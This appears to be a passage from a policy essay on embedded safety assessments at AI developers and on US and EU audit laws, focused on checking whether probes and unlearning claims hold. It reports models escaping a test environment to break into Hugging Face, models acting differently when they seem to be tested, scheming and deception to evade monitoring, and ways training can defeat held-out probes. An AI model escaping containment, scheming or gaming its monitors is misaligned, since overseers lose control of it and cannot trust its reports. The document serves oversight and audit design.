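An enclave can run an agreed test on a finished model, but it can't show how the developer produced that model. To learn that, an auditor needs the training code, logs and saved checkpoints, which developers keep on their own systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants have long had on-site inspectors.

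*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first embedded assessment at a leading AI company to March 2026. One person from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assessors could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

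In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, unilaterally committed to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. When Charnock, Williams and colleagues wrote about it later that month, METR's three-week test was the only embedded assessment Anthropic had hosted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September.

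### The four assessments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its descriptions of the work at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine four claims that Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks every developer to support:

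1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The model never attempted it while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them.

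METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. METR can sample the run's checkpoints, read transcripts of the model's attempts and choose its own priorities within the agreed run and resources. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

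Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, such as those for deception and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their unedited chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may also run some of their own tests.

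Goodfire, the interpretability company, has the task closest to a representation audit. Its researchers will use the company's software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. The passages Mowshowitz quotes give no length for this work and do not list the models or layers Goodfire may examine. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

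This looks much like contract work to Mowshowitz. It may well make the models safer, but Goodfire's role is different from an auditor's. If OpenAI's engineers change a model in response to readings from a Goodfire probe, that probe is no longer held out, so someone else would have to check the result with probes that neither Goodfire nor OpenAI had used.

Mowshowitz also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the prospect of a future offer would give Goodfire a serious conflict of interest if it had to decide whether OpenAI's models passed an audit.

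### The published terms

OpenAI's announcement includes protocols for scope, on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce gives the fullest account of how such protocols work in practice.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI supplies the devices, computing power and workspace. It must also approve each Transluce employee and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI. If that fails, Transluce can take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, through which the board of the OpenAI Foundation provides independent oversight. Transluce can also approach the committee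 directly.

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which set out its earlier terms for outside testers, says that the company offers them all compensation, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results.

The rules on publication have changed more. The sample contracts from 2025 required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated their own terms as confidential. In the new pilot, Apollo and Transluce may describe the conditions they work under. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can conclude.

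Two restrictions would be serious in a representation audit. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to report the refusal. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, although the committee will receive its complete findings. If that rule covered discarded checkpoints, an auditor who found that OpenAI had chosen checkpoints by their probe scores might be unable to publish the comparison that proved it.

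Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that a third rule in OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, allows time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible for a security hole, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. But if an auditor reports that a probe can still detect a trait that was supposed to have been removed, the quickest fix may be to train the model until that probe fails. The auditor should therefore test the repaired model with a different probe before calling the problem solved.

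### Employee-like access and Apollo's complaint

The pilot gives outsiders much less access than an employee normally has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

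OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, whose terms are separate from Altman's pledge.

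Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, called the pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired him by then, so his view is not neutral. Transluce's statement is harder to discount because Transluce is taking part in the pilot and hopes for a second one. It says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

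Apollo made a more specific complaint in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

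In November, OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first stage of the work, but did not say how many models or which parts of their training. The evidence is fairly clear that the pilot falls short of the September pledge, but the November description is too vague to show whether OpenAI has given Apollo less than it agreed to then.

If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could check the first of its four claims for only a fraction of one model's training. It could hardly check the third, because training records do not show what a model did when OpenAI's staff later used it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

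### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, offer a way to make such comparisons more precise. They consider separately what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has. They then combine these into three access levels, matched to different readings of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Each level includes everything in the one before. The last column below applies their scale to the tests in a representation audit.

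| Level | Access to the model | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, raw chains of thought, a version without refusal training, filters switched on or off | Prompting |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Relearning tests, reading token rankings |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, retraining towards any chosen objective, full access to filters | Linear and nonlinear probes |

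AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. AL1 comes with basic facts about the training data and a list of the developer's safeguards. AL3 adds a detailed breakdown of the data and the full reports and transcripts of the developer's own tests.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 now without much security risk. AL2 would allow a relearning test but not a representation audit in the strict sense. Their general account of partial access includes looking at activations, but their list for AL2 does not, so a developer could meet the AL2 standard without letting an auditor fit any probes.

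None of the pilot's partners matches a single level on this scale. METR and Transluce appear to have roughly AL1 access to models, since OpenAI describes sampling checkpoints and reading outputs but not retraining or examining activations. METR's elicitation experiments may go further. Both also receive some information that belongs at higher levels, such as internal transcripts. Apollo's published access is similar but includes more information about training, although the dispute makes it unclear how much of this Apollo will get.

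Goodfire's analysis of model internals seems to require at least part of AL3. In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, so Goodfire's work could be an important first. But the AL scale measures only access, so it does not distinguish an auditor who reports to the public from a specialist who mainly helps the developer.

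The pilot does well on the amount of time it gave assessors. Apollo had four months, or more than 80 business days, and Transluce had six weeks, or nearly 30 business days even allowing for the winter holidays. METR's test at Anthropic had about 15.

### What training records can reveal

The scale also omits the information that matters most when a developer may have optimised against the audit. Even at AL3, the lists do not include the rewards used in training or the reasons for choosing one checkpoint over another, and the accompanying text refers to "post training details" without specifying them. An auditor could have every weight of the final model and still not know whether the developer had trained it to score low on the probe.

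In the first section's example of 100 submitted models, a model that passed had an 18% chance of still holding the target if the developers had not adjusted their models to the audit, and a 50% chance if they had. Suppose half of the developers adjusted their models, and the auditor cannot tell which. About 28 models that hold the target will then pass, along with 45 clean ones, so a model that passes has a 38% chance of holding the target. The auditor could use training records to determine whether 18% or 50% applies to a particular developer, which cannot be determined from the passing score because it is the same in either case.

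Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly against testing only the final checkpoint. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that someone is testing it.

An auditor checking whether a developer used the audit's measure in training would start with the code that calculates the loss or reward. If a probe's score appears there, the developer trained on it directly. But a probe can affect training without appearing in that code. For example, one of Wehner and Fritz's training methods used probes only to rank the model's responses. The auditor therefore also has to trace how the developer selected and labelled the training data.

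To detect selection between checkpoints, the auditor would look for probe scores in the reports that engineers read during the run and in the documents that explain why they released one checkpoint and not another. If the auditor can also test the discarded checkpoints, they can see whether the probe's score fell together with other signs of the trait. In Google's accidental experiment, two such measures moved in opposite directions, which an auditor with only the last checkpoint could not have seen.

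The records of one run may not be enough. Suppose a team tries 12 unlearning recipes, each with a 5% chance of producing a model that passes the audit but still holds the knowledge. If the recipes are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one produces such a model. If the team releases the model with the best score, the log of that run may contain no sign of a problem, because the selection took place between runs. The auditor also needs to know about the other 11 runs, so a scope of "one part of one model's training" would be a severe limit, however good the records inside it.

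Employees may know about abandoned runs that the official records leave out. Von Arx argues that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots, and internal messages could do the same. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer's remark that the team "picked the one the probe liked" could not go into a report by itself, but the auditor could use it to decide which records to request.

Even a complete search finds only the measures the developer recorded. A developer could run tests on another system or, as in the earlier work on forged training logs, supply a false account. The auditor must also judge whether the developer's own probe resembled the secret one closely enough to matter. A clean record should therefore raise confidence in a pass, but it should not replace the other tests.

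### The cost of working inside

An auditor who works on the developer's devices cannot easily keep a test secret. If the auditor runs a held-out probe, the developer might learn the statements, the layer and the probe family in a single session.

One solution is to use two teams. An inside team works at the developer and examines how it trained and selected the model. An outside team writes new statements and runs its probes in an enclave after the developer has frozen the model. The inside team can tell the outside team which measures the developer used, so that the outside team can avoid them. The outside team should tell the inside team nothing about its secret probes, since an inside assessor could accidentally reveal their design in ordinary conversation.

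Working inside can also make evaluators dependent on the developer. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard cannot address the hope of future access, which may lead an evaluator to soften a report. He illustrates this criticism with an invented case and does not show that any evaluator has softened a report.

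Transluce still has an incentive not to criticise OpenAI, because the two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Apollo complained publicly less than three weeks after the announcement, so the risk of losing access does not always keep an evaluator quiet. Fixed contracts that the developer cannot cancel over an unfavourable report would reduce the pressure, as would funding from someone other than the developer.

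### What access to the weights requires

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe interfaces that give evaluators white-box access, letting them study a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators might still be able to reconstruct parts of the model, so their paper suggests borrowing protections from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator opens, screened staff and supervised rooms for sensitive documents.

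Such controls can conflict with the auditor's freedom to choose the tests. A common security rule gives people only the information their task requires, but an auditor often learns what the task requires by following up something unexpected. An interface that returns activations from only one approved layer would be secure but nearly useless for a secret probe. The auditor should be able to record any layer, fit any probe and retrain a copy of the model without explaining each choice beforehand. For other requests, Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the developer agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator.

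The developer also needs some control over who sees its weights. It can reasonably reject an assessor who has a conflict of interest or poor security habits, but it could misuse that power to keep out the most sceptical assessors. The agreement should therefore limit the grounds for rejection and let the auditor report each refusal. To protect the developer's secrets, Charnock, Williams and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods, which restrict where assessors can work afterwards. Assessors should face a similar restriction on taking a job with the developer, to protect the auditor's independence.

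Finally, the auditor must be able to publish the limits of the audit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, control the text and be free to indicate which redactions affect the conclusions. A representation audit's report should state which checkpoints and runs the auditor examined, which layers they could record and whether they could see how the developer chose the released model. Finding no use of the probe in training is weaker evidence if the auditor saw only one of 12 runs.

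## Laws and agreements on who audits and with what access

OpenAI could decide how much its assessors saw because it had given them access voluntarily. A legal right of access would put an auditor in a stronger position. By December 2026, a few governments had written rules on outside audits of AI developers, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors. None of these rules deals specifically with representation audits. How useful they are for such an audit depends on who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, whether the tests can stay secret, what happens after a failure, and whether a changed model needs a new audit.

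### The rules so far

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

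The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord leaves room for later legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

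According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The companies will also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

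It is also unclear what the auditor will examine. The accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls, while the December statement describes an auditor "to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An auditor of controls could confirm that a developer ran its own probes on schedule without recording any activations itself.

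The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires third-party audits of large AI developers. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States to do so. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

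California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same thresholds but does not require audits. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how it uses third parties to assess that risk. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a 2025 draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out this requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require audits either.

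Other states have started with rules on who may audit. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California passed two further measures in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia ordered a study of how to license auditors.

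Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task. The Commission can do this when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate a "systemic risk", such as a large-scale threat to public safety. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, adds detail on how developers of the most capable models should assess them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

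| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Developer | Developer | No audit required | Commission |
| Auditor's access | Not specified | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Left to the developer | The model, through an interface or other technical means |
| Names activations or weights as something to give the auditor | No | No | No | No |
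| Right to keep tests secret | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| After a failure | Company fixes the problem and its board oversees this | Published report, possible fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Possible fines up to $1 million for breaking the law | Commission can demand changes or withdrawal, and impose fines |
| After a change to the model | Not mentioned | New transparency report, next audit within the yearly cycle | New transparency report | No automatic new evaluation |

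### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accord lets the companies choose their auditors. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls to judge them, and two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the problem is real. In a representation audit, a firm that had taught the developer to use probes in training could also certify the result.

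Illinois closes some of these gaps. The auditor must have shown competence in this kind of work and must employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

The developer still picks the auditor and pays its fee every year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects four renewals. A harsh report then puts $4 million of future income at risk, even though this year's fee is safe. Having a regulator assign the auditor would reduce the pressure to write a lenient report.

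The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports these laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron's bankruptcy exposed the bad audit, but if a model retains hidden knowledge of a dangerous virus, that may never come to light. A careless auditor could therefore certify models for years and keep an excellent reputation.

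Licensing would give the authorities another way to discipline auditors. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a bill in Congress, not yet law, under which a federal official would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". The largest developers would have to retain one for continuous assessment, but could still choose among the licensed firms.

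The Commission chooses the evaluator when it uses Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it on its behalf. The Act leaves the procedure for selecting those experts to implementing rules. Under the code of practice, however, the developer looks for its own external evaluators, and it may go ahead without them if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

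That excuse may often be available. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to meet the Illinois requirements at first, because traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or institutional independence. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Krywko quotes him in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as arguing that nobody can audit a role that is missing from the audit team. A representation audit team would need at least one person who can follow the developer's inference code and another who knows the subject well enough to write new test statements.

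### What the auditor may see

The Illinois act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. As Latham & Watkins describe them, the audit provisions don't mention activations or weights. Elsewhere, the act requires the developer to protect weights from theft.

An auditor could argue that access to activations is reasonably necessary, but the strength of that argument would depend on what the developer had promised. The Illinois audit assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own published framework. If the developer promised in that framework to check an unlearned model with held-out probes, the auditor has good grounds to request those results and perhaps the means to repeat the test. If the developer promised only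 to question the model, a demand for activations would be much harder to justify. A developer can therefore narrow an audit years in advance by promising less in its framework.

The act also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The act could well cover a claim to have removed knowledge of a dangerous virus, but it would not cover a claim to have removed toxicity or one person's medical records.

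SB 53 gives no outsider a right to examine a model. Like the Illinois act, it mentions weights as something to secure, but it does not mention activations.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act offers the best legal basis for a representation audit. It lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another, and usually returns only outputs. The article does not mention activations or weights, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. A developer might dispute that reading, but could be fined for refusing access.

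The code of practice is less definite about outside evaluators chosen by the developer. It calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found three reasonable readings of that term. The evaluator gets activations only under the most generous one.

Even full technical access may not be enough. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

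### Whether the test can stay secret

None of these rules gives an auditor the right to keep a test secret from the developer, and some make secrecy harder. The Illinois act lets a developer restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or remove materials, and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. An auditor who has to fit a probe on the developer's computers will struggle to keep the probe secret.

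The auditor's report must also describe the methodology and the kind of information reviewed. The developer receives the full report and publishes a redacted version within 30 days. If the description includes the probe's design, the auditor will need a different design the following year. A description such as "linear and degree-2 probes at several layers" might satisfy the act without revealing much, but the act's enforcers have not yet decided how much detail they expect.

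In the EU, a request for access must state its purpose and reasons. The developer would therefore learn that the Commission was worried about, say, biological weapons, but not necessarily which test it planned to run.

A model may detect an audit even when its developer doesn't know about it. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effect was small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer did. The prompts should therefore not reveal the audit, for example through an account in the auditor's name.

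Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the published official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. In 2014, researchers from West Virginia University published measurements taken on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software fix, but California's regulator retested them and still found too much pollution, and in September 2015 the company admitted the deception. The US Environmental Protection Agency then added tests that it refused to describe to carmakers beforehand, and from 2017 the EU required road measurements before approving new types of car. The case supports using secret tests for AI models and retesting them after any repair, but the comparison fails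 in other ways. A car on the road emits nitrogen oxides continuously, and an instrument can measure them without anyone understanding the software. A model can hold dangerous knowledge without showing it in ordinary use, so monitoring that use may find nothing. Volkswagen also cheated deliberately, whereas a developer can accidentally train a model to pass a probe.

### What happens after a failure

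Under the accord, the company is supposed to fix any problem the auditor finds, and its board committee is supposed to make sure it does. The accord does not require disclosure outside the company.

In Illinois, the auditor must describe every material deviation from the act and recommend improvements. The developer sends a redacted copy of the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A bad report does not automatically stop a release.

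The act also leaves unclear what an auditor should do with an inconclusive result. The report has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied". Suppose the developer's framework promises to verify every removal with probes, and the developer runs them, but its positive control fails. The developer has kept its promise, but nobody knows whether the knowledge is gone. An auditor could fairly report compliance, which readers might mistake for proof of removal. State guidance could prevent this by requiring auditors to state separately whether the developer followed its procedure and what the results show about the model.

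SB 53 does not require an audit, but it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could cover a claim that a model has lost knowledge it still holds. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would probably not apply to an engineering team that chose the recipe with the best probe score and sincerely believed it had worked. The exemption is fair to honest developers, but it means the law does little about accidental false passes.

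SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The definition excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so an auditor who uncovered a hidden goal this way might find the most important fact about the model without triggering a report. Trahan's bill would go further by requiring a licensed auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter to a federal official within 72 hours.

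The Commission has much stronger powers. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, roughly a hundred times the $3 million maximum for a repeated violation in Illinois. A developer might well decide that delaying a release would cost more than the Illinois fine.

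### When the developer changes the model

The annual Illinois audit examines the company's compliance rather than each model. Before deploying a substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report with a summary of its own risk assessments, but it doesn't need a new audit. A company that updates a model every month could make about 11 changes between audits. California requires a similar report but no audit. The accord does not address changed models.

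These rules are much looser than AILuminate's, under which any change that affects the system's workflow makes it a different system. They also leave "substantially modified" open to argument. For example, rounding a model's weights to make it cheaper to run can undo unlearning, though it may look like routine engineering.

Under the EU code of practice, developers should keep their risk assessments up to date, but they are excused from external evaluation if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. A developer that has used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model might claim this exemption on the grounds that the removal made the model safer. It would then avoid the external evaluation that could test this unverified claim. Regulators could prevent this by refusing to count a removal as a safety improvement until someone outside the company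 has checked it.

Private standards may move faster. Desai mentions a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute and AIUC that combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly testing would shorten the time a changed model goes unexamined, but it would also give the developer more results to learn from, and none of the laws discussed here limits repeated attempts.

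### Proof of erasure under the GDPR

Most of these rules concern disasters, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a more ordinary demand for proof of unlearning. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent that its use depended on or when the organisation had no right to use the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims.

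The article does not mention AI models, weights or activations, and it sets no test for whether data has been removed from a trained model. The regulation still requires organisations to show that they comply. A developer that answers an erasure request by retraining, unlearning or adding an output filter must therefore justify its choice without knowing what evidence will be enough.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, in which case the GDPR no longer applies to the model. The chance of extracting personal data from the model, directly or through queries, must be insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

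This standard is closest to the strictest of the four meanings of "removed" in the first section, that nobody can recover the information by any practical means. A failed linear probe would be far from enough to show that a model meets it. The model from which Hu and colleagues recovered forgotten postcodes would not meet it if an attacker could plausibly obtain the model's token rankings. Whether a model meets the standard may therefore depend on how the developer releases it, since outsiders are unlikely to retrain a model whose weights they cannot obtain. But the board's opinion gives no numerical threshold, and it concerns anonymity rather than a single person's request.

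The GDPR is stricter than the American rules about who chooses the auditor. National data protection authorities can carry out their own audits, demand information and enter premises, and the company has no say in who audits it. However, the authorities lack a standard audit to use. The maximum fine for violating people's rights is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The dispute over compulsory audits

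Supporters of outside audits disagree about how soon to make them compulsory. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside audits could reduce conflicts of interest and draw on a wider range of expertise than internal reviews. But it stresses that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

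That warning applies to representation audits. If a law required only an independent probe test, a linear probe on edited activations would meet the requirement, and the developer could advertise the pass.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to learning by doing. It supports California's approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It argues that rigid rules could quickly become outdated but that waiting would leave society exposed, so the first laws should generate evidence for later ones. It also calls for California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. SB 53 currently makes developers disclose a good deal but does not require outside inspection of a model's internals, so it relies more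 on trust than on verification for representation audits. One of the report's writers works at Transluce, and another has since joined Anthropic.

The Illinois requirement remains contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. One objection is that any outsider with access to the weights might leak them or lose them to a hacker. To address this, the act lets the developer control where and how the auditor works, but this exposes the test to the developer. An enclave like the one in the Gemini pilot could better protect both the developer and the auditor, but the act does not require developers to accept one.

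Cost is a stronger objection to auditing small companies than large ones. Desai warns that very expensive audits would shut out smaller developers, but the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue avoids most of this problem. Validating an audit on 58 planted and clean models would take about 2,800 hours at the pace of the UK institute's sandbagging game. If specialists cost $300 an hour, that is $840,000, or 0.17% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Making the test models would cost extra, and developers could share that expense only if their models were similar. Training a reference model from scratch could cost far more, so a law requiring one for every claim would face a serious objection on cost.

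Trade secrets are the hardest to settle because the developer knows best what is secret and has the most to gain from calling information secret. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he reserved the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged and security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a proposal that includes such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redaction to be a political and commercial matter rather than a technical one.

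Chiodo goes too far, because publishing a model's architecture or the exact statements in a secret test could do real harm. But a regulator can see those details without the public seeing them. The Commission's staff and experts have a duty of confidentiality, and the AI Act does not let a developer refuse an evaluation just because its model contains trade secrets. Illinois could adopt a similar rule by requiring the auditor to send the unredacted report directly to the attorney general.
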